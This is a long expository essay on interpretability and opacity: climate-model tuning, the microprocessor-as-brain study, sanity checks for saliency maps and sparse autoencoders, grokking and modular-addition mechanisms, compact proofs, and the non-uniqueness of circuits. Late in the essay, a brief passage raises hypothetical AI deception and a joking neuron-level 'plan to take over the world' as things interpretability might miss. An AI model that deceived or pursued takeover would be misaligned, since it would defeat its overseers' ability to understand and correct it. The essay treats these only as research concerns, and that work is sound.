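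The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh blames the failure on the network not representing the physical processes that link the variables. Modellers tune written parameterisations to the present climate too, so these can also go wrong in a warmer one, but a physicist can read a written scheme and look for the assumptions that warming would violate. A network may not need to represent the processes to avoid the failure, however. In 2024 Tom Beucler and colleagues showed that networks stay accurate across a much wider range of climates if researchers use physical knowledge to rescale the inputs, without writing the processes into the network. For instance, researchers can supply relative humidity instead of the amount of water vapour.

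Nearly everything in a conventional climate model has a purpose that someone can state, even where it misrepresents the physics. Early simulations of the atmosphere became unstable because of the way they divided up space and time. Akio Arakawa fixed this with a scheme that kept the total energy of motion constant, although in the real atmosphere friction turns some of it into heat. Training sets a neural network's weights, and they have no such stated purposes. Doboszewski and Elder, drawing on other philosophers, distinguish between explaining why the weights have the values they do and explaining why a given input leads to a given output. ARC's analysis of the two-neuron network provides only the second kind of explanation, since it does not explain why training left the two multipliers slightly unequal.

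Florian Boge draws a different distinction, between *how* a network learns and *what* it learns. The first is the way training changes the network in response to data. The second is whatever the network has picked up from the data that makes its predictions succeed. Google researchers found a simple example of the second when they repeatedly altered an image of random noise to make a network more confident that it showed a dumbbell. The resulting pictures contained arms as well as weights, presumably because the training photographs had often shown someone lifting the weights. Creel doubts that the researchers would have discovered this from the network's correct answers alone.

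Boge's own example comes from particle physics. In 2014 Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained a deep network and several other kinds of program to recognise collisions of scientific interest in simulated data. The other programs did much better when they received quantities that physicists had worked out from the raw measurements, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed. The deep network did only a little better. It had evidently extracted most of the same information from the raw measurements, but the researchers could not tell from its score in what form.

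Researchers can sometimes find out what a network has learned without examining its internals. In another particle physics study, Spencer Chang and colleagues removed the information about one quantity from the data and trained the network again. A large fall in accuracy meant that the network had been using that quantity. The test does not explain how training works, which supports Boge's view that the two kinds of opacity are independent. For science, knowing what a network has learned may matter more than knowing how training works, since, as Emily Sullivan argues, people can learn about the world from a model without knowing how its programmers implemented it.

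Boge argues in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that complex simulations lack this second dimension of opacity, because the people who build them start from an idea of what they are simulating. Tuning weakens the contrast. In the example of the ice and the clouds, the tuned number for the clouds compensates for an error in the ice. A modeller who sees only the number's final value cannot tell what in the observations determined it, but still knows that it is supposed to describe clouds.

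### One problem or several

*In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart, 2026) asks whether "opacity" names one problem, given how many distinctions are in use. Beisbart collects scientists' complaints about machine learning, such as the difficulty of predicting what a model will do, and treats them as symptoms, with Humphreys's definition as a possible diagnosis. He finds that unknown steps are part of the cause in some forms of machine learning, and that another part is the lack of informative higher-level descriptions of these models. "Opacity" could therefore be an umbrella term for all the difficulties, or a name for the one problem that does most to explain them.

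Not knowing a model's individual steps is unlikely to be the one problem in climate modelling. The team that made 300 runs found the source of the excess warmth, although nobody could have followed even one run step by step. Someone who had followed them all might still have missed it.

The lack of a higher-level description fits that case better. The modellers gained a short causal account in which emissions change the aerosols, aerosols change the clouds, and clouds change the temperature. But the cosmologists already had an excellent high-level description in their equations, and the errors were in the code that implemented them. When the tuning of a model's clouds hides an error in its ice, a later team needs a record of who adjusted what, and why.

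The umbrella term covers all of these cases, but it is of very little practical use to a modeller because they need different remedies. For example, a modeller cannot recover the reasons for an undocumented tuning decision from a careful series of runs, or find a mistake in an integration routine from a complete record of tuning.

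## A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Unlike a climate modeller who traces an error to the clouds, someone studying a computer chip can check their conclusions against a known answer, because engineers gave every part a purpose. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording used a chip to test the standard methods of neuroscience. They borrowed the idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether biologists could fix a radio. He suspected that they would collect many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them, and record which damage went with which fault.

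### Three games on one chip

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Computer System, a games console. Enthusiasts had already dissolved the casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A transistor is a tiny switch that an electrical signal turns on or off. A simulator based on this map generates about 1.5 gigabytes of data for each second of the chip's activity. It reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which is far more detail than neuroscientists have for any brain.

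Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play and had no joystick, so the chip only started each game and drew its opening pictures.

Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and fetches the next. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the decoder switches on an arithmetic unit, which takes the numbers from small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. A game is a list of instructions on a cartridge, and no part of the chip is devoted to any particular game.

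### What the methods found

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal or patient can no longer do after that part is damaged. Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each of three games. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of 200 stopped two, and any one of 186 stopped only one. Damaging any one of the remaining 45 per cent made no difference. Someone who did not know how the chip works might conclude that some of its transistors are specifically for *Donkey Kong*.

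Suppose the opening of *Donkey Kong* uses an instruction that moves the digits of a number one place to the left, and the other two games do not need it so early. Of the three games, damage to the circuit for that instruction would then stop only *Donkey Kong*, though it would also stop any other program that used the instruction. The damage does cause the failure, but it is a mistake to name the circuit after the only one of the three tested tasks that happened to need it.

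A neuron is *tuned* to a stimulus if it fires more for some versions of it than for others, such as edges at one angle. For each transistor, Jonas and Kording plotted how often it switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors had strong, tidy tuning curves. The researchers showed five of these, and knew from the chip's design that none directly controls brightness. Their activity probably tracks brightness because both change with the stage of the game. If a program runs one set of instructions while it draws a dark sky and another while it draws a bright score, every transistor that the second set uses heavily will appear tuned to bright pixels.

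They also looked for correlations among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, as if each transistor switched independently. But a model that assumed independence was badly wrong about how many would switch at once. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in living neurons and hoped it would reveal how neurons interact. The chip produces this pattern even though its parts interact in a very simple way, so the pattern is weak evidence about what kind of system produced it.

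Brain scanners and many electrodes record the average activity of a whole region. When the chip's activity was averaged in the same way, it showed rhythms that differed from region to region, much like a brain's, but they play no part in the computation. Jonas and Kording then applied Granger causality, a technique that tests whether the past activity of one region improves predictions of another. It correctly linked the registers to the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. A researcher without the chip's design could not have told which links were real.

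The most successful analysis of the recordings was *dimension reduction*, which summarises many signals as mixtures of a few. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors during *Space Invaders* to six patterns. They chose six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They then compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed the clock, the regular beat that keeps the parts in step, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. The chip uses both signals in every program, so a researcher learns almost nothing from finding them about how it adds two numbers. Without the 25 known signals, a researcher would also have had trouble saying what the six patterns were.

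In an earlier analysis, the same two researchers used only the wiring to sort the transistors around three registers into types, including those that store a value and those that invert a signal. These types reflect real differences in use, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. But a list of types explains little of what the circuit does.

### Marr's levels

Jonas and Kording judged the results by the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 scheme, which separates three questions about any system that processes information.

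| Level | Question | The 6502 chip | ARC's hand-built two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does it solve? | Carrying out any list of valid instructions | Finding the smaller of two numbers |
| Algorithmic | By what procedure? | Fetch an instruction, decode it, carry it out, repeat | Find how far each number exceeds the other, then compare |
| Physical | In what parts? | Transistors and their wiring | Two neurons and ten weights |

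The researchers had a complete description of the chip at the physical level, and could predict anything it would do by running the simulation. Their methods did not recover the procedure the chip follows, or the hierarchy of registers, adders and gates that carries it out. By choosing games as the behaviors to study, the researchers also misdescribed the problem that the chip solves. The chip carries out instructions, and *Donkey Kong* is one set of them, so a search for the parts responsible for *Donkey Kong* could not have succeeded.

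More data would not have helped, since the recordings were already complete and free of noise. Jonas and Kording suggest several changes that might have helped. If the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one addition, the effects of damaging a transistor would have been much easier to interpret. With better theories, the researchers would have known what to look for. Someone who knows that computers contain adders can search for one, and a one-bit adder has only three binary inputs (two digits and a carry), so eight trials can fully test a candidate. Looking for hierarchy or combining data from several processors might also have worked better.

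Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes a similar approach. A researcher would work out the function of each module, then use the wiring to combine the modules into a description an engineer would accept. It is difficult to find where one module ends and the next begins. The article points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has this kind of hierarchy.

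The experiment has limits as a criticism of neuroscience. Jonas and Kording say that they checked the naive use of each method, and a good experimenter would have chosen more revealing tasks than the start of three games. Brains also differ from chips in ways that affect how well the methods work. For example, a brain can often work around damage, whereas almost half of the chip's transistors are indispensable to every game. The study shows that methods such as tuning curves and damage studies can produce orderly, publishable results about a system without revealing how it works, but it does not show that they mislead neuroscientists about brains.

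### Running a method where it ought to fail

People who study neural networks have the same advantages Jonas and Kording had. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that access to a network's numbers is like knowing every connection and every neuron's activity in a human brain. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that networks should be comparatively easy to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. The 6502 is closed and deterministic too, but its designers chose the procedure it follows, while a network's procedure comes from training. Researchers who study networks therefore usually have no known answer to check their explanations against.

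Researchers can still run a method on a system with nothing to find, just as a chemist can check an arsenic test on pure water. For a method meant to explain what a network has learned, that system is a network with random weights.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this with *saliency maps*, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until it could no longer recognise anything. Some methods, such as guided backpropagation, still produced nearly the same maps. These maps resembled the output of a program that traces edges, which depends on the image and not on what the network has learned. The fault was easy to miss because a map that outlines a bird looks to a person like a good explanation of the answer "bird". Other methods passed because their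 maps changed, but this shows only that the maps depend on the weights, which could also be true of a wrong explanation.

Sparse autoencoders have had similar trouble. When researchers trained them on language models with random weights, the features received overall scores close to those of features from trained models. One reason may be that text itself has structure. A random network still gives the word "Paris" its own pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a "Paris" feature even though the network has learned nothing about Paris. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but the usual average scores do not separate them from the rest.

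*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised the tool instead of the network. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which stores the pattern of activations that each feature stands for. The researchers left one or the other at its random starting values, or let the decoder move only slightly from them. The features of these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for those of fully trained autoencoders. On artificial data made from known features, ordinary autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of the features while reconstructing 71 per cent of the variation. So neither interpretable features nor a good reconstruction is strong evidence that an autoencoder has found the units a network uses.

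Another check is to train the same tool twice and compare the results. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much worse a model's predictions became when they removed each one. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The cause was a few activations much larger than all the others. An autoencoder can reproduce these large activations with many different sets of features, just as 10 can be 7 + 3 or 6 + 4. The features in a set also contain unwanted parts that cancel each other out. Removing one feature leaves some of these parts uncancelled, which makes the predictions much worse, so the feature looks important for much the same reason that some transistors looked essential to *Donkey Kong*.

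The dominant signal also inflates the usual measure of accuracy. If it makes up 99.9 per cent of the variation in a model's activations, an autoencoder that reproduces it perfectly and misses a third of everything else will still account for about 99.97 per cent of the total. Delisle and Tan found nearly the same result in Qwen-2.5-7B, where an autoencoder scored 99.96 per cent despite an error of 33 per cent in the rest of the signal. When they removed the dominant signal before training, between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models, up from between 4 and 39.5 per cent. This repaired the ranking, but still only 44 to 68 per cent of all features recurred.

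Another test is whether a method is useful. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, which tests how well methods detect concepts in language models and steer the models' behaviour, though later work disputes that result. Newer tools that turn activations into sentences need their own checks, because the sentences can be false.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

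Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In the best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it puts unrelated concepts on the same neuron if they rarely occur together. The case for giving up on neurons is now weaker, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a language model's computation takes no more neurons than autoencoder features.

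In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He had helped establish the older view, but now argues that most neurons have one main meaning and seemed unreadable because of poor tools and flawed network designs. When he re-examined the cat and car neuron, he saw that it detects a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

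Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. In a version with the same size and training data but a better design, Cammarata counts 99 to 100 per cent as easily readable. That result supports his complaint about design more than his complaint about tools, because the readable neurons are in a different network. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7 per cent of them in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, and that he now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70 per cent have one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*,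 thezvi quotes his preliminary figures for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 per cent have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of weights.

A random sample of 500 gives the GPT-2 XL figure a margin of error of about four percentage points. The greater uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning, since someone could reasonably say that "iy" and "do it yourself" are two. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still mix unrelated things. thezvi also warns against reading the figures as a rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent on one scale. The 2023 project graded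 each description by how well another model could use it to predict the neuron's activations, which is a harder test than having one main meaning.

A determined reader can find a theme in almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, and suggests that the common factor could be that they are all produced in Italy. New examples can test that label: if it is right, Italian tractors should activate the neuron and German sports cars should not. The label for one of Cammarata's neurons held up in a similar test. The neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words there too. The figure of 90 per cent would be more persuasive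 if the same people had used the same tools to produce a figure for a network with random weights.

Even if every neuron's label is correct, the labels may leave out something important. The Hindustan Times reports Nanda's objection that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee that their understanding is complete. A neuron for pointed objects might, in combination with one for socks, be part of a plan to take over the world. The example is deliberately absurd, but GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and no one can infer what a pair does from two separate labels. The 6502 microprocessor supports Nanda's objection, because engineers fully understand each of its transistors, which are only switches, yet Jonas and Kording still could not identify the adders from the transistors.

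*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives two more objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because someone may know what nearly every neuron responds to but almost nothing about how the neurons together produce an answer.

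Cammarata offers a partial reply in passages that thezvi quotes, where he compares a network to a jigsaw in which each piece a researcher understands narrows down what the neighbouring pieces can be. He therefore expects that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, such as those behind deception. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he also says that he now thinks of neurons less as nouns and more as "control flow", the part of a program that determines which steps run. Understanding neurons in this way would mean knowing the procedure, the level that Jonas and Kording's methods missed. Researchers have recovered a procedure from the weights of a small network trained on modular addition, but nobody has yet done so for a whole language model.

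## A network that learned modular addition: a mechanism found, and its rivals

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113 and recovered the procedure it had learned. The network was a transformer, the type that language models use, with only one layer. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use modulus 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With modulus 113, 100 + 50 is 37.

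The task has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training questions but did badly on the test questions. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed success that researchers call *grokking*. Anyone can get the finished network's answers to all 12,769 questions, so only its method of computing them is left to explain.

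### From numbers to angles

The network treats each number as a position on a circle. For example, 5 + 4 with modulus 7 is 2. Seven numbers spaced equally around a circle are about 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself. These give the point's horizontal and vertical position, which is (−0.223, −0.975) for 5 and (−0.901, −0.434) for 4.

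It then combines the two points using rules from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The results are about −0.223 and 0.975, the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, where 2 lies. The two angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is the same point after a full turn, so the network never has to divide by 7.

Finally, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's point and the point it has just calculated. The score is 1 if the two points coincide and falls as they move apart.

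| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 5 + 4 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, very close to the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses five circles and adds up the scores. Each circle has its own *frequency*, which is how many places a number moves around the circle when it increases by one. The five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

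### What the interventions showed

The researchers found signs of the circles throughout the network. The numbers it stores for each input are made up almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and its later parts use five of them. Of its 512 neurons, 433 each closely follow waves of a single frequency. The researchers then altered the network to see which of these patterns it depended on.

They measured the effects by the network's *loss*, which approaches zero as it gives more probability to the right answers. The original loss was 0.00000024. If the explanation is right, everything that matters passes from the neurons to the output as ten quantities, a cosine and a sine for each circle. When the researchers kept only these ten, the loss halved. When they removed the ten and kept everything else, it rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random. They also removed individual frequencies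 from the output scores. The loss clearly rose when they removed any of the explanation's five frequencies, but not when they removed any other. Removing all the others at once cut the loss by 70 per cent, so most of what the explanation leaves out seems to be noise.

These findings explained the network's delayed success, though they added nothing to what was known about the finished network's answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, a tester would have seen almost no change in the network's results on new questions. But when the researchers recalculated the loss using only the five frequencies that the finished network relies on, they found that it was already falling during this period. The network had built the circles well before its answers improved. The sudden improvement came as a penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised. Recalculating the loss this way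 requires only the output scores, so someone who knew which frequencies to look for could have done it with grey-box access.

Knowing what to look for matters for multiplication too. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use almost every frequency, which suggested a much messier procedure than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the method of analysis. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying them means adding exponents. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6, because 3⁶ is 1. When a researcher lists the inputs by exponent instead of in numerical order, the weights of a network that multiplies modulo 113 show a few clean frequencies, as the addition network's do.

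### Clock and pizza

The rules for adding angles require the network to multiply one input's cosine or sine by the other's. A transformer can do this with *attention*, the step that mixes information from different positions in proportions that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they had fixed, so that it could only add the two inputs' points. Both learned to add modulo 59 without errors. The researchers concluded that the standard network used Nanda's procedure, which they called the clock, and the other used a new one, the pizza.

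The pizza procedure uses the midpoint between the two inputs. With modulus 7, 5 and 4 sum to 2, and their midpoint is at 231.4 degrees. The inputs 1 and 1 also sum to 2, and their midpoint is at 51.4 degrees, exactly opposite. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line, like finding the right slice of a pizza. It needs absolute values to treat opposite directions alike, and neurons that replace negative totals with zero can compute these easily.

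The pizza procedure has a weakness that the clock does not. The numbers 3 and 6 also make 2, but they are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, compared with 0.90 for 5 and 4. All the lines meet at the centre, so they are hard to tell apart there. In the network with fixed attention, the score for the right answer did depend on the distance between the two inputs. When the researchers removed all but one of this network's circles, it got every question wrong at certain distances. The pizza formula then accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for 75 per cent. Two such networks give identical answers, so a black-box tester cannot tell them apart, but a grey-box tester can do so from the scores.

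Many networks followed neither procedure. By the researchers' strict test, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles, so most networks trained on this task did not use the field's best-understood mechanism.

Researchers also disagree about whether the clock and the pizza are really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) regard them as two versions of a more general procedure that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer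 is the one that belongs to every group. This theory implies that a network needs only about as many frequencies as the logarithm of the modulus. The researchers found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler ones.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not occur in practice. They examined the totals that neurons receive in two of the networks Zhong's team had trained, one of each kind, and found that both sets of totals formed the filled disc that midpoints produce. They also proved that the clock cannot arise if each neuron adds a wave for one input to a wave for the other, and the two waves are shifted in statistically similar ways. Nearly all the networks they trained met these conditions.

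If the 2025 results are right, Nanda and colleagues correctly identified the circles and the final scoring but misdescribed how the network combines the two angles. Their interventions could not have revealed this because they mostly tested what the neurons pass on, and the pizza procedure passes on the cosine and sine of the same sum, only scaled by the distance between the inputs. An intervention supports an explanation only at the steps where a rival would predict something different. Zhong and colleagues did measure a difference in scores between the two kinds of network, so the networks are not identical. They may begin in the same way and diverge later.

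### Proving a score

Researchers can also use an explanation of a network to prove that it performs well. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs gives its exact accuracy but takes a great deal of computation. The researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to guarantee a minimum accuracy with much less computation.

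The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to most. Its output is a weighted mixture of contributions from the four numbers. The researchers proved that if such a network is right on certain simpler sequences, it must also be right on the original. For 9, 40, 22, 31, the simpler sequences keep the largest number and the last one, and use at most one other, as in 9, 40, 9, 31 and 22, 40, 22, 31. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power. A shorter proof also treats the numbers well below the largest together, because they get very little attention.

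| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also group the small numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for adding up components | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantee gets weaker because the proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies, and some of the short proofs guaranteed almost nothing. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

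The guarantee of 95.31 per cent is a poor estimate of accuracy, since ten thousand random tests would put the figure close to 99.9 per cent. Unlike an estimate from a random sample, though, the proof cannot be wrong through bad luck. It also certifies particular sequences, so an adversary choosing among them will never find an error. The method is safe to use even with an explanation that may be wrong, because the theorem holds for any weights. A mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but not make it false. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading explanations on accuracy and simplicity, whatever technique produced them.

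The main obstacle is noise. If a hundred errors, each of size 1, are as likely to be positive as negative, they will usually add up to about 10 in either direction, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can explain why they cancel out. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a network separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suggest describing the typical case instead of the worst case, as ARC's methods for estimating a network's behaviour from its weights also aim to do.

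Later work has had partial success. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the method to the neurons of modular addition networks. It treats a layer of neurons like the thin strips used to estimate the area under a curve. Calculus gives the exact area, and the width of the strips limits the error, so there is no need to run the layer on every input. Writing a proof by hand would be impractical for a language model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to build one from a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, and tries the idea on a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories.

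The proof gave a meaningful guarantee for single layers of neurons but not for the whole model. Each layer can magnify the errors of the one before, and if ten layers each triple an error, it ends up 59,049 times as large. The proof also assumes that one feature dominates each neuron at any moment, but the strongest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total on average. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy, but the whole-model guarantee was still not meaningful. So nobody can yet prove much about even a small language model from an explanation of its parts.

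### One network, thousands of explanations

Researchers have proposed at least two explanations of the addition network, and a network for a much simpler task can have thousands. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit by computer.

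They followed the two usual routes to an explanation. In the first, an investigator finds a circuit that does the task without the rest of the network and interprets its neurons as logical operations such as AND and OR. In the second, the investigator starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that match its steps. To check the match, the investigator changes a step in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons in the network, and sees whether both give the same result. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which always give the same output but have different intermediate steps.

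| What might have been unique | What the researchers found in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit that does the task | 85 circuits that do it perfectly |
| The interpretation of a given circuit | About 536 consistent interpretations per circuit |
| The algorithm that matches the network | Both of the two algorithms tried match perfectly |
| The place where the algorithm runs | 159 perfect matches in all, with several places for each algorithm |

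The first route alone gives 45,543 explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations found by this route rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network had more than one interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

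Here the researchers had every weight and could make any intervention, but they lacked a standard strict enough to choose between descriptions that all fit. This differs from the problem of the sealed counters, where the tester lacked information about the inside of the box.

The counts probably overstate the problem for richer tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so apart from a little added noise, each neuron takes only four values, and many logical labels will fit them. An explanation of the addition network has to fit 12,769 pairs, and the pizza formula makes a specific prediction about the score for each one. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

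### Interchangeable or in conflict

Researchers usually find circuits in language models with automated tools, which remove connections between a model's components and keep those that matter for a task. Two studies from 2026 reach conflicting conclusions about what it means when these tools return different circuits.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a sequence by copying from an earlier occurrence of it. The researchers varied only how common the words were, and the circuits for common and rare words had different connections. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, so the difference between the circuits did not show that the models handle rare words differently. In every model except the smallest,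 a core of shared connections achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction on words of the same frequency also produced different circuits that worked equally well.

A test that finds no difference might be insensitive. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or answering from memory, and confirmed that the rules used different components. Their tests detected the difference. They acknowledge that the tests would have missed very small differences and any inside a single component.

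Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached the opposite conclusion with GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Mahale ran the search with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. Mahale then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, which requires an account of a high-risk system's general logic. The most common statement, at 41 per cent, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in the early layers. The next, at 28 per cent, attributed it to a few components, mainly in the late layers. Two circuits chosen at random led to different statements 73 per cent of the time.

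Mahale answers Makou and colleagues directly. The circuits' behaviour agreed hardly more often than chance, whereas interchangeable circuits should behave alike. The circuits were still not arbitrary, since the statements changed less often than they did for random circuits of equal size.

Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. Some of Mahale's methods also measure different things. About half of the surviving circuits came from a measure called comprehensiveness, which usually records how much damage removing a circuit does, while other measures record whether the circuit can do the task alone. Nearly a third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and some of these may be necessary for the task without explaining how the model does it.

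That cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the statements still differed 59 per cent of the time when all the circuits came from the same measure. Even by Mahale's lowest figure, with size held constant and left out of the statement, two analysts would disagree 27 per cent of the time about whether the early, middle or late layers were responsible. So Makou and colleagues have shown that different circuits can be the same mechanism, but an investigator has to test this in each case. Neither study has applied its tests to the other's model.

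### Does it matter if the explanation is useful?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict or control a network. The rival accounts of the addition network show how this might work. The clock and the pizza predict different scores for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, so anyone who needs to know where a network is least certain can use those scores to choose between them. The pizza and the remainder procedure make no conflicting predictions here, so on this view there is no need to choose between them.

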